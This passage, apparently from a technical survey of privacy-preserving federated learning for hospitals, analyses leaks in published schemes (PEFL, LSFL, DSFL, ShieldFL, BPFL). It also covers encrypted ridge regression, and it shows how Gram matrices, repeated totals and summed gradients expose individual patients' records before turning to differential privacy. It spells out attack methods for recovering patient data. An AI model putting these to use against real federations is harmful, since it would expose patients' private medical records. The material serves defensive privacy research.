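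In an even simpler attack, the key holder can sign up as an ordinary participant and submit its own update. It then knows one of the values in the median step, so it can work out the added number and subtract it from everyone else's values. Schneider and colleagues point out that PEFL's threat model permits this.

Schneider and colleagues first published their findings in January 2023. By September 2024 the PEFL paper had 206 citations, and they listed four later papers that repeated its errors or reused its construction.

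LSFL, a scheme from 2023, uses no encryption. Each hospital draws noise $\epsilon$, sends its update plus $\epsilon$ to one server (the selector) and its update minus $\epsilon$ to the other (the aggregator). The mean of the two shares is the update. To find outliers, the aggregator takes half of each share it holds, subtracts the average update and sends the results to the selector. With an average update of 22, this could look as follows:

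| Hospital | Update | Selector's share | Aggregator's share | Aggregator's message to the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 17 | 7 | −18.5 |
| B | 30 | 27 | 33 | −5.5 |
| C | 24 | 32 | 16 | −14 |

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that one hospital that colludes with the selector can expose all the others. If A tells the selector its missing share, 7, the selector can double the gap between B's message and A's, which is 13, and add 7 to get B's missing share, 33. The mean of 27 and 33 is B's update, 30. The messages already fix all the missing shares relative to one another, so the selector needs only one of them per weight to work out the rest. *FheFL* (2023) notes that a server could get this share by registering a fake participant.

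Herath and colleagues propose DSFL as a replacement for LSFL, but it still has the weakness that they found in LSFL. DSFL gives the aggregator the true totals of small random groups of updates. In their example, two of the groups of three share two members, so subtracting one total from the other leaves the difference between the two remaining members' updates. If either of these members colludes with the aggregator, the aggregator can work out the other's update. They argue that nobody can recover a single update because there are more participants than groups, ten and seven in their example, but this does not prevent recovery through collusion.

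DSFL also adds noise to ordinary numbers, with a standard deviation of 20, and Herath and colleagues claim "information-theoretic privacy" for it. The noise hides any single weight well, but a share still reveals a little about every weight, and this adds up over a whole network. ResNet-18, one of the networks they tested, has about 11 million weights. If a server held one share and had two candidates for a hospital's update that differed by 0.01 in each weight, it could pick the right one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With uniformly random masks and wrap-around arithmetic, it could do no better than guessing.

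### ShieldFL, and a repair that needs only addition

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, also found reused noise in ShieldFL, where two servers each hold a share of the decryption key. The servers compare each update with a baseline, initially the previous round's total. They use cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. One server adds noise to the encrypted update and baseline, and the other finishes decrypting them and multiplies them entry by entry. The first server draws new noise for each hospital's update but reuses its noise for the baseline.

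Suppose the baseline is 7, hospital A's value is 4 and hospital B's is 9, all modulo 100. With noise of 57 for A and 91 for B, the decrypting server receives 61 and 64 in A's comparison, and 0 and 98 in B's. Subtracting modulo 100 shows that A is 3 below the baseline and B is 2 above it. The baseline is the previous total, which every hospital knows because it needs it for training. If one hospital tells the server that the baseline is 7, the server can work out every hospital's update.

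Wu and colleagues write that different noise for the two lists would make the similarity come out wrong. For ShieldFL this is a mistake. The hospitals scale their updates to length 1 beforehand, so the similarity is just a sum of products, and the masking server can correct each product whatever noise it used. Suppose it adds 57 to A's 4 and 33 to the baseline's 7. The decrypting server gets 61 and 40 and returns an encryption of their product, 2,440, which is 40 modulo 100. The masking server then subtracts

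$$33 \cdot 4 + 57 \cdot 7 + 57 \cdot 33 = 2{,}412 \equiv 12 \pmod{100},$$

which leaves 28, the product of 4 and 7. It can do this under Paillier encryption, since it knows both noise values and holds encryptions of the 4 and the 7. The method resembles the multiplication of secret shares described earlier.

Wu and colleagues propose a repair that uses a two-key version of CKKS. The masking server multiplies the encrypted lists itself and adds noise only to the products, before the other server decrypts them. This also cuts the exchanges between the servers from four to two. The noise must still be different for each hospital. Their protocol description specifies a separate draw each time, but their security proof omits the hospital index from the noise, so a programmer who worked from the proof could reuse the same noise and bring the leak back.

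In either repair one server still learns how similar each hospital's update is to the baseline. The leakage statement should mention this.

### A leak the designers accepted

Nie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, noticed that their server could subtract masked updates from one another and accepted this. Their scheme, BPFL, has one server. The hospitals agree at the start on a secret mask $r$, and all of them add it to their models in every round. Each hospital also sends a zero-knowledge proof that its model lies close to a reference model that the server trained on data of its own. The proof reveals nothing else to the server.

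Nie and colleagues' privacy argument has several problems. They say that the server can learn only the difference between two hospitals' models, not the weights themselves, and that they know of no attack that recovers training data from such differences.

The server can make a more useful subtraction. It computed the masked global model from which the hospitals started the round, and that model carries the same $r$. If the global weight is 0.53, $r$ is 0.30 and hospital A's trained weight is 0.62, the server holds 0.83 and 0.92. The difference, 0.09, is exactly the change made by A's training, and gradient inversion attacks work from such changes. The division that recovers a patient's record from some networks doesn't need the weights. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, each client made five passes through its data, which would spoil the division, but that protection comes from the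 local training rather than the mask.

The weights aren't very secret either. For handwritten digits, the server accepts a model only if its Euclidean distance from the reference model is at most 0.93. Each model has 24,000 weights, so the typical gap per weight is at most 0.93/√24,000, or 0.006, which means the server already has a close copy of every model it accepts. For colour photographs the limit is looser, about 0.055 per weight.

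The privacy theorem also contradicts a remark in the same paper. According to the proof, the server could not tell if every masked model were replaced with an independent random one. But two hospitals with identical models would send identical messages, and independent random models would almost never match.

The shared mask also saves little time. Applying it takes a single addition, and fresh pairwise masks would take a fraction of a second longer, whereas producing the zero-knowledge proof took 28.2 seconds for a small network. Replacing the shared mask would mean redesigning the proof, however, because the server checks that every hospital used the same $r$.

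I would not accept this trade for hospital data.

### Solving a regression without decrypting $G$

A regression needs no comparisons, so its masks can be fresh every time. Giacomelli, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-preserving ridge regression with only linearly-homomorphic encryption*, showed how an evaluator and a key holder can solve $Gw = Q$ while the key holder decrypts only scrambled numbers. The evaluator starts with encryptions of $G$ and $Q$ and draws a random invertible table $R$ and a random vector $\rho$. It computes encryptions of $GR$ and $Q + G\rho$, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so Paillier encryption suffices. The key holder decrypts both, solves

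$$(GR)\,z = Q + G\rho$$

and returns $z$. The evaluator then computes $Rz - \rho$. Since $Rz = R(GR)^{-1}(Q + G\rho) = G^{-1}Q + \rho$, the result is $w$. For ridge regression, $G + \lambda I$ takes the place of $G$ throughout.

In this protocol the evaluator ends up with the weights. To hide them from it, the hospitals can add the vector $r$ from the repaired regression scheme, which they choose themselves and show to neither server. The combination is a sketch, and a cryptographer should check it before anyone uses it on patient data. It is easiest to follow without $\rho$ at first:

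1. The owners agree on $r = (5,-3)$. Each uploads encryptions of its parts of $G$ and of $Q + Gr$, and the evaluator adds them up. It now holds encryptions of $G = [[4,2],[2,3]]$ and $(22, 9)$.
2. The evaluator draws $R = [[1,1],[0,1]]$ and computes an encryption of $GR = [[4,6],[2,5]]$.
3. The key holder decrypts $GR$ and $(22,9)$, solves $4z_1 + 6z_2 = 22$ and $2z_1 + 5z_2 = 9$, and returns $z = (7,-1)$.
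4. The evaluator computes $Rz = (6,-1)$, which is $w + r$, and sends it to the owners. They subtract $(5,-3)$ and get the weights, $(1,2)$.

The table $R$ hides $G$ only if the evaluator draws it with equal probability from all invertible tables in wrap-around arithmetic. Modulo 101 there are 103,020,000 invertible two-by-two tables. If $G$ is invertible, each of them equals $GR$ for exactly one $R$, so the key holder learns nothing else about $G$ from the one it sees. The $R$ in the example is a simple one that keeps the arithmetic short. Its determinant is 1, so $GR$ has the same determinant as $G$, which is 8. An evaluator that drew only such tables would leak the determinant of $G$. If $G$ has no inverse, for instance because two features are identical, then $GR$ has none either, and the key holder can tell.

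Weights are usually fractions, and wrap-around arithmetic turns these into whole numbers. With a ridge penalty of 1, the weights in the example are $(1, 1.5)$. Modulo 101, the 1.5 becomes 52, because 2 · 52 = 104 ≡ 3. The owners recover 3/2 from 52 by finding the only fraction with a small numerator and denominator that equals 52 modulo 101. This works if the modulus is long enough. By the bound of Giacomelli and colleagues, 10 features with three decimals and 1,000 patients need a modulus of about 620 bits, and 40 features with 100,000 patients need about 3,030, which just fits a 3,072-bit key. In their tests, rounding to three decimals changed the model's error by roughly one part in 10,000.

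### What colluding parties could read

Leaving out $\rho$ opens a gap. Suppose one owner tells the key holder $r$ and the weights. The key holder then knows that $w + r = (6,-1)$, and that $G$ times this vector is $(22,9)$. With $g_{11}$ emergencies, $g_{22}$ diabetics and $g_{12}$ patients who are both,

$$6g_{11} - g_{12} = 22, \qquad 6g_{12} - g_{22} = 9 .$$

The number of patients with both features cannot exceed the number with either one, and only the counts 4, 3 and 2 meet that condition. A larger model would not be safer, because a real modulus is so much longer than the totals that each row of $G$ would almost certainly be the only small solution, and standard lattice methods could find it.

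So the evaluator should keep its own vector $\rho$. With $\rho = (2,1)$, it adds $G\rho = (10,7)$ under encryption, and the key holder gets $(32,16)$ and returns $(8,0)$. The evaluator multiplies by $R$, which leaves $(8,0)$ unchanged here, and subtracts $\rho$ to get $(6,-1)$ as before. The servers now run the protocol of Giacomelli and colleagues on $G$ and $Q + Gr$ instead of $G$ and $Q$. The protocol is otherwise unchanged, so its security argument still applies to the exchange between the servers, while $r$ hides the result.

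| Who | Readable numbers in its view | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | $R$, $\rho$, $(8,0)$ and $w + r = (6,-1)$ | Nothing about the totals or weights |
| Key holder | $GR$, $(32,16)$ and $(8,0)$ | Nothing, except whether $G$ has an inverse |
| Evaluator and one owner | The same as the evaluator, and $r$ | The weights |
| Key holder and one owner | The same as the key holder, $r$ and the weights | The weights |
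| Both servers | Every hospital's part of $G$ and of $Q + Gr$ | Every hospital's $G$, and how the hospitals' own best-fit weights differ |
| Both servers and one owner | All of the above, and $r$ | All totals, for each hospital, and the weights |

If both servers collude, $r$ still partly hides the weights. The servers could rule out every $r$ that implies impossible totals, such as a negative number of days, and so narrow the weights to a plausible range.

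Hospitals often fit a ridge regression several times with different penalties and keep the best. They need a new $r$ for each fit. If they reused $r$, the evaluator would get $(6,-1)$ without a penalty and $(6,-1.5)$ with a penalty of 1, and learn that the penalty lowers the diabetes weight by half a day. A very large penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so the evaluator would get almost exactly $r$. The evaluator also needs a new $R$ for each fit. If it used the same $R$ for penalties of 0 and 1, the key holder could subtract $GR$ from $(G + I)R$ to get $R$, and then work out $G$.

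The key holder should also answer only one request per fit. Otherwise, an evaluator that broke the protocol could send $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$ in place of the masked totals. The two answers would give it the inverse of $GR$, from which it could compute $G$.

Giacomelli and colleagues suggest another way to keep the weights from the servers. The key holder returns an encrypted answer, the evaluator finishes the calculation under encryption, and the owners, who each hold a share of the key, decrypt the result together. The owners must therefore be online at the end, whereas with $r$ each owner only does a subtraction.

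### Compared with garbled circuits

Nikolaenko and colleagues solved the same equations inside a garbled circuit. Joye (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression Without Garbled Circuits*, called the circuits the main bottleneck of that system and replaced them with homomorphic encryption. Akavia, Shaul and colleagues (2019) later built on the protocol of Giacomelli and colleagues. Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data*, kept the circuit but changed the solver inside it to conjugate gradient descent, which approaches the solution in steps. For more than 100 features, they found this solver faster and more accurate than the earlier one.

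| System | Method | Records and features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaenko and colleagues | Garbled circuit | 51,000 and 22 | 3 minutes |
| | | 100 million and 20 | 8.75 hours |
| Gascón and colleagues | Garbled circuit, new solver | 1 million and 100 | Under an hour |
| Giacomelli and colleagues | Random table $R$ | 10 million and 20 | Under 2 minutes |

Giacomelli and colleagues report that the garbled-circuit system of Nikolaenko and colleagues takes more than 50 minutes on 10 million records, while the system they propose takes 2 minutes. This comparison probably overstates their advantage. In the earlier system, every record comes from a different user, so the evaluator has to add up millions of encryptions, while Giacomelli and colleagues split the records among ten owners who add up their own first. Five hospitals would also add up their own records first, and a garbled circuit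 for about 20 features should then take minutes at most.

The garbled circuit for 20 features requires 270 megabytes of traffic, while the whole exchange with $R$ requires 1.3 megabytes. For 100 features, Giacomelli and colleagues estimate at least 3 gigabytes for the circuit of Gascón and colleagues, while their own protocol needs less than 120 megabytes for 100,000 records. Hospitals with ordinary connections could handle either approach.

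Garbled circuits, however, can also compare numbers, so they could run a lasso regression without showing anyone which weights are zero. They can also be extended to protect against servers that cheat, while the table $R$ protects only against servers that follow the protocol. Nikolaenko and colleagues describe a version that stays private against a malicious evaluator, and Gascón and colleagues measured little extra overhead for a stronger version of their solving step.

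A garbled circuit can hide the weights from the evaluator as well. The owners would split $r$ between the two servers as secret shares, and as its last step the circuit would add $r$ to the finished weights in wrap-around arithmetic.

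## What decrypted totals reveal about individual records

The random table $R$ and the garbled circuit hide a regression's totals from both servers. But in secure aggregation and in the repaired regression scheme, the cloud reads some totals by design, and it can learn about a patient from them without breaking any encryption. How much it learns depends on how many patients the totals cover, how many totals it collects and what it already knows.

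### Reading a Gram matrix entry by entry

Most regressions have a constant term, for which the hospitals add a column of ones to the features. With that column, the five patients in the earlier example give these totals:

| | Constant | Emergency | Diabetes | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Emergency | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The first three columns are $G$ and the last is $Q$. The top left entry is the number of patients, and the rest of the top row holds the sums of each feature and the outcome. Dividing these sums by 5 gives the averages. As before, the 2 counts the patients with both features.

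Four of the five patients were emergencies, so one was not. Subtracting the second row from the first gives that patient's whole record, (1, 0, 1, 2), which means no emergency, diabetes and two extra days. Of the four emergency patients, two had diabetes and two did not. The pair with diabetes stayed 8 − 2 = 6 extra days in total, and the other pair stayed 2 in total.

Analysts who want standard errors also need the sum of the squared outcomes, which is 24 here. Subtracting the first patient's 4 leaves 20. One pair of the remaining outcomes adds up to 6 and the other to 2, so their squares can add up to 20 only if the first pair is 3 and 3 and the second is 1 and 1. The cloud now has all five records, though it can't tell which hospital each came from.

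Measured features such as age give averages, variances and correlations. Suppose 100 patients have ages that sum to 6,000 and squared ages that sum to 370,000. The average age is 60, and the variance is (370,000 − 100 · 60²)/99, or about 101, so the standard deviation is about 10 years. If their blood pressures sum to 14,000, the squares to 2,000,000 and the products of age and pressure to 850,000, the correlation is

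$$\frac{850{,}000 - 100\cdot 60\cdot 140}{\sqrt{(370{,}000 - 100 \cdot 60^2)(2{,}000{,}000 - 100 \cdot 140^2)}} = \frac{10{,}000}{20{,}000} = 0.5 .$$

Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024) do the reverse calculation in *Linear mixed modelling of federated data*, rebuilding the Gram matrix from the averages, the covariances and the number of patients. A hospital that withholds its Gram matrix but shares these figures has therefore disclosed the same information. They tested this on 15,068 Covid test records from 70 clinics of an American children's hospital. From each clinic's summary they generated artificial records with the same totals, so that ordinary software could fit the model, and the estimates matched those from the real records.

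Changing the method of solving the regression may not hide $G$ either. *Privacy of federated QR decomposition using additive secure multiparty computation* (Hartebrodt and Röttger, 2022) studies methods that split the feature table $X$ into a private part and a small triangular table, which every participant learns. Multiplying the triangular table by its transpose gives $G$ again. Of the three standard ways to compute the split, two leaked critical data even under secure aggregation.

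The artificial records of Limpoco and colleagues have the same Gram matrix as the real records but differ from them, so a Gram matrix alone does not determine the records. If the entries could be any numbers, infinitely many tables would have the same Gram matrix. But a column for diabetes holds only zeros and ones, which rules out almost all of those tables.

### A clinic with three patients

Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, found that a Gram matrix from the same Covid data reveals three yes/no variables for each of the cardiology clinic's three patients. The variables are positive test, male, and sample taken at a drive-through. The matrix has 1 in the first two diagonal positions and 0 everywhere else, so one patient tested positive, one was male and nobody used the drive-through. The zero where "positive"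 meets "male" means the positive patient was not the man. The patients must therefore have been a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. A quarter of the 70 clinics had four patients or fewer.

For larger tables, Hanada and colleagues use integer programming. They list every possible pattern of answers (8 for three variables, 1,024 for ten) and have a solver assign one pattern to each patient so that the totals match. They tested this on random tables with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 variables, running each combination 10,000 times. Each entry was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without noise on the totals, the solver often recovered the table, especially with few patients.

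With three variables, four patients with the answers 100, 010, 001 and 111 produce the same Gram matrix as four with 000, 110, 101 and 011, because in both groups two patients have each feature and one patient has each pair of features. A table is ambiguous exactly when it contains all four patterns from either group, so every site with three patients or fewer is fully exposed. If all eight patterns are equally common, as in the simulation, only one table fits for about 96% of sites with five patients, 53% with ten and 5% with twenty.

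Adding variables to the model helps the attacker. Each new variable adds one unknown per patient, but it also adds a total for every variable already in the model.

### Totals over many sites

Hanada and colleagues assume that the server receives each site's Gram matrix separately. This also happens in Alsulaimawi's basic protocol, where clients upload their matrices in readable form. The smallest site is then most at risk, however large the federation. Summing the matrices under encryption before decrypting anything removes that problem. With three yes/no variables and 15,000 patients, the cloud still learns how many patients have each pattern, up to one unknown number, but most of those counts will be in the hundreds or thousands.

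Some models cannot be fitted from the sum of all sites' totals alone. Hanada and colleagues let each site have its own baseline, so their formulas weight each site's totals by a factor that depends on the site's size, and the sites cannot just add their totals together and send one matrix.

Even a sum over every site exposes patients with rare features. Each entry in the diabetes row of $G$ is a sum over the patients who have diabetes. If a single patient among the 15,000 has some rare disease, the row for that disease is the patient's record, and the matching entry of $Q$ is the patient's outcome. Adding hospitals doesn't help unless one of them has another such patient. So the hospitals should merge rare categories before they compute any totals, and agree on the smallest number of patients that a column may describe.

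An attacker who already has someone's record may only want to know whether that person was in the data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test for this. The federation publishes a few directions along which the donors vary most, and the attacker measures how much of the person's record lies outside those directions. That amount tends to be smaller for people whose data helped determine the directions. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker tests the published result, not the messages.

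*Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) describes such a test, in which the attacker saw only how many people were at each place and time. With groups of 100, and an attacker who knew where some users had been, including the target, the test scored up to 0.83 on a scale (AUC) where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Group size and the length of the period strongly affected the result.

### One patient more

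Large totals protect patients only as long as the cloud never sees two of them that differ by a few people. Suppose the hospitals retrain after adding one patient, with features $x = (1, 52, 1)$ for the constant, an age of 52 and diabetes, and an outcome of 7.4. The cloud subtracts the old totals from the new ones and gets

$$G_{new} - G_{old} = xx^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 52 & 1 \\ 52 & 2704 & 52 \\ 1 & 52 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_{new} - Q_{old} = 7.4\,x = (7.4,\; 384.8,\; 7.4).$$

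The first row of the first difference is the patient's record, and the first entry of the second difference is the patient's outcome. This is true however many patients the old totals covered.

If several patients join at once, the difference is the Gram matrix of the newcomers alone, so the cloud can learn as much about them as the server that received a tiny clinic's matrix could learn about its patients. Suppose two patients join, and the difference shows that their ages sum to 113, their squared ages sum to 6,425 and one of them has diabetes. Their ages differ by $\sqrt{2\cdot 6425 - 113^2} = 9$ years, so they are 52 and 61. The entry for age times diabetes is 52, so the younger patient has diabetes.

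Such pairs of totals arise easily in ordinary work, for example when a patient withdraws consent, a hospital misses a deadline and joins the second run, or an analyst repeats the regression for patients over 18 only. Cross-validation that leaves out one hospital at a time is worse, because subtracting each total from the full total gives one hospital's complete matrix.

In the repaired regression scheme, the evaluator sees $G$ but only masked weights. After one run without the newcomer and one with them, it would know the newcomer's age and diabetes status. It would not know the outcome, provided the owners drew a fresh $r$ for the second run. The scheme that scrambles $G$ with a random table would not reveal the age or diabetes status either.

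The weights can replace $Q$ in this attack. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights before and after the patient joins, and $G'$ is the new Gram matrix, then

$$G'(w' - w) = x\,(y - x^T w).$$

The right-hand side is the patient's record multiplied by the old model's error on that patient. For example, the five-patient model has a constant of 0 and weights of 1 and 2. If the added patient has diabetes, was not an emergency and stayed five extra days, the old model predicts two days, so the product is (3, 0, 3). The constant's entry in every record is 1, so the first number in the product is the error, 3. Dividing the product by 3 gives the record, (1, 0, 1), and adding 3 to the prediction gives the stay, 5 days.

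*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this kind of relation to recover a deleted record from the linear models before and after the deletion. An attacker without $G'$ needs to estimate it, perhaps from data on similar people. The same paper found that current membership tests do little better than guessing on a single linear model trained on tabular data. Even if a regression looks harmless when first published, the hospitals can expose a patient by publishing it again after deleting that patient's record. For other kinds of model, *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) uses a simpler test for whether a given record was deleted. Models usually fit their training data better than other data, so an attacker with both models can check whether the second fits the record noticeably worse.

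Running the aggregation in an enclave does not hide individual updates if the provider can run it twice. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes a malicious server that averages 50 updates and then repeats the average with one left out. If the two averages are $M_1$ and $M_2$, the missing update is $50M_1 - 49M_2$. An honest-but-curious provider would not do this on purpose, but it would hold the same two averages if a job crashed and restarted with one upload missing. The enclave program should therefore refuse to release a second result for the same round.

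### Gradients that add up to a Gram matrix

A cloud that sees only summed gradients can also recover the Gram matrix $G$. In linear regression, half the total gradient at weights $w$ is $Gw - Q$. For the two-feature example, $G = [[4,2],[2,3]]$ and $Q = (8,8)$, so the cloud would receive (−8, −8) at weights (0, 0), (−4, −6) at (1, 0) and (−6, −5) at (0, 1). Subtracting the first from the other two gives (4, 2) and (2, 3), the columns of $G$. The weights in real training are less convenient, but any three rounds work if their weights don't lie on one line. As in the attribute inference attack on a single hospital, the cloud needs $d+1$ rounds for $d$ weights, and every hospital must use all its records in each round.

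*Quantification of the Leakage in Federated Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar leak in logistic regression, which predicts yes/no outcomes. Additive encryption cannot handle logistic regression's usual loss function, so some systems replace that function with a quadratic approximation. The gradient is then $\frac14 X^TX\theta - \frac12 X^Ty$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and it reveals $X^TX$ in the same way. If all the features are yes/no, a solver can usually recover the records from $X^TX$. The paper's attacker is one of two participants and subtracts its own gradient from the sum to obtain the other's.

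With five features, the solver recovered batches of three, five and eight records in under a second, but several tables matched the batches of nine and eleven. With ten features or more, it solved every batch. Eleven records with twenty features took 27 minutes on a desktop processor. If the data also contain measured features, the method still recovers the yes/no columns.

With three or more participants, Li and colleagues treat the sum as the gradient of one pooled batch. They conclude that a curious participant can still recover everyone else's records but cannot tell whose they are. This conclusion is too strong for large federations, because a larger batch should also produce more ambiguous tables, as their tests with five features suggest.

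The attack reportedly breaks down when a participant takes several steps on different batches before uploading, because infinitely many sets of matrices then fit the update. I would not rely on this for protection, because when the steps are small, the update is very nearly what one step on all the batches together would produce. The attacker then gets an approximate Gram matrix of the participant's whole data.

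### One round of neural network training

A neural network's update does not reduce to a Gram matrix, so the question here is how well other owners' updates hide one owner's. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a curious server that follows the protocol and sees one sum from the first round of training. Given two candidate updates, the server must determine which one a particular client sent.

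The server first simulated 25,000 updates on data of the same kind to learn what the other clients' updates usually add up to. It then subtracted each candidate update from the sum and checked which remainder was closer to that usual total. For example, if the sum for one weight is 67, the candidates are 25 and 45, and the others usually add up to about 42, then 25 is the better guess because it leaves 42, while 45 leaves 22. One weight may leave a lot of doubt, but each further weight adds evidence.

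Ngo and colleagues used 100 clients, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. For a model of census data with 210 weights, the server could keep both kinds of error at 0.5%. For one that recognises digits, with 7,850 weights, the errors were smaller still. Going from 60 to 90 clients helped very little. They explain this with a measure of how far apart the two candidates look to the server, which in the worst case is at least

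$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of other clients. To make the server wrong 40% of the time in each direction, $\Delta$ has to fall to 0.5, which takes at least 16 other clients per weight. For the digit model that is about 125,000 clients.

The test favors the attacker, though. The server knew both candidates exactly, and Ngo and colleagues picked the pair easiest to tell apart out of thousands. The candidates also came from different data sets, not from one hospital's records with and without a certain patient. One patient among 400 changes a hospital's update far less than a switch of data sets does, so the experiment is better evidence about hiding a hospital than about hiding a patient.

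### Separating owners over many rounds

When different owners take part in different rounds, the cloud can solve for their individual updates. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C held 12, 30 and 25. If each sends the same value every time and the cloud sees A + B = 42, A + C = 37 and B + C = 55, it can calculate A's value as (42 + 37 − 55)/2 = 12.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows how to separate individual users' updates from their sums without knowing who took part in which round. Besides the sums, the server had only a count of how often each phone had trained in every block of ten rounds, which operators collect to monitor battery use. A solver then looked for the participation history that matched both the counts and the sums. In a synthetic test with 1,024 users, a tenth of them active per round, it recovered the whole history from 2,048 rounds.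 It failed when there were fewer rounds than users.

In the main experiments, the server broke the protocol by keeping the model fixed so that each user's updates stayed similar. A supplementary test with 100 users and 200 rounds used an honest-but-curious server and let the model train normally. Success depended almost entirely on how many local training steps each user took between uploads. The solver recovered the whole history at up to 16 steps, 30% to 52% of it at 32 steps, and none of it at 64 or more. With a learning rate ten times higher, the attack usually failed even after little local training.

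Separating the summed updates gives the server each user's own gradient again, which makes it much easier to reconstruct images. Lam and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by PSNR, where higher is better, with one image per user. Attacking a single user's gradient gave 36.5 decibels, while attacking sums over 2, 4 and 32 users gave 18.8, 13.9 and 6.1.

The hospitals' cloud can recover individual updates more easily than Lam's server because it already knows who took part in each round. It can use ordinary least squares to estimate each hospital's average update. With five hospitals, five rounds can be enough if the combinations of participants are linearly independent.

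The server can also learn about a client's records without recovering its whole update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses a score that is a weighted sum of the update's entries, trained to be high when a certain record or property is present. The total's score is the sum of the clients' scores, so each round gives one equation with only one unknown per client. The attack trains a separate scoring model for each round and combines their evidence, which makes it more robust when some rounds give poor guesses. Separating the clients' scores gave more accurate membership tests than separating their full updates, and the server follows the protocol throughout.

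### The case for large, stable cohorts

If the same hospitals take part in every round, every sum has the same members, so nobody can use differences in membership to isolate one hospital's contribution. Hospitals that stay online can arrange this more easily than phones. They can agree to skip a round when one of them is missing, instead of releasing a total for the remaining four.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, give the main theoretical argument that sums over many owners reveal little. They measure leakage as *mutual information*, the number of bits that the sums reveal about one owner's data. For training with one step per round, they prove that the leakage from a round is at most

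$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of owners, $B$ the batch size, $C$ a constant that depends on the gradients, and $d^*$ the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$. A larger model leaks more only if it raises $d^*$. In their experiments with a small image network, the leakage fell below 5% of the information in a batch once 20 users took part. It also fell with larger batches and rose with the number of rounds, and training with several local steps showed the same pattern.

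This is consistent with Ngo and colleagues' result. A batch of photographs contains many thousands of bits, and 5% of that is more than enough to answer a yes/no question, which takes one bit. Elkordy's result makes it unlikely that the server can rebuild a whole batch from the sum, but it doesn't stop the server from learning whether a particular hospital used data set 1 or data set 2.

The proof also assumes that every owner draws its data from the same distribution, but a children's hospital and a cancer centre treat very different patients. $N$ counts only owners who don't collude with the server.

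The bound is weak for five hospitals. Its second term alone allows 0.16 bits of leakage per direction in every round, compared with 0.037 for 20 owners and 0.007 for 100. For a model with ten weights, that term allows 1.6 bits of leakage about one hospital's data per round, or about 160 bits over 100 rounds if the leakage adds up. A record of ten yes/no answers contains at most 10 bits. The server may not be able to extract 160 bits, but the bound doesn't rule out that it learns several patients' records.

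## Limiting what totals and weights reveal with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what a total reveals by adding random noise that stays in the result. A mask cannot do this, because the owners or the server remove it before they use the total. With masking alone, hospital A's 12 and hospital B's 30 add up to exactly 42. With noise, the total might come out as 39 or 47, and no single party knows the error. The noise makes the total less accurate, but it lets the owners state how much a reader of the total could learn about one patient.

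### The definition and a worked case

Take two versions of the pooled data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one patient's record. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, any result is almost as likely with a patient's real record as with a different one. Suppose an attacker knows every other patient's record and thinks two versions of this one are equally likely. Leaving $\delta$ aside, a result released at $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise the attacker's confidence in either version to 73% at most. The limit rises to 95% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The $\delta$ allows for rare results that break the limit, and owners usually set it far below one divided by the number of patients.

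The *Gaussian mechanism* adds an independent draw from a normal distribution to every number it releases, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the *sensitivity*, the most that replacing one record can change the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each entry. With three yes/no features, a patient who has all three adds 1 to each of the nine entries of the Gram matrix $G$, a change of size $\sqrt 9 = 3$. Replacing a record removes at most 3 and adds at most 3, so Hanada and colleagues use the bound 6, or $2p$ for $p$ variables. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $6 \cdot 4.85$, or about 29.

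That bound is larger than necessary. The largest real change, from replacing a patient who has every feature with one who has none, is 3, so noise of 15 would be enough. The examples below still use the published bound.

If 50 sites have 5,000 patients in total and half of them have a certain feature, the entry for that feature is about 2,500, and noise of 29 is about 1% of it. If a three-patient clinic added the same noise to its own matrix, it would send numbers like −17 and 41 in place of 0 and 1. This would protect the clinic's patients but make its matrix useless on its own. If all 50 sites added the full noise before sending, the noise in the total would be $29 \cdot \sqrt{50}$, or about 206, which is 8% of the entry.

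The hospitals must also protect $Q$. If they scale the length of stay to between 0 and 1, the outcome counts as a fourth variable, and the bound rises from 6 to 8.

Nothing that anyone computes from the noisy totals can weaken the guarantee. Once the hospitals have released a noisy $G$ and $Q$, they can try as many ridge penalties as they like and reveal nothing more.

### Sharing out the noise

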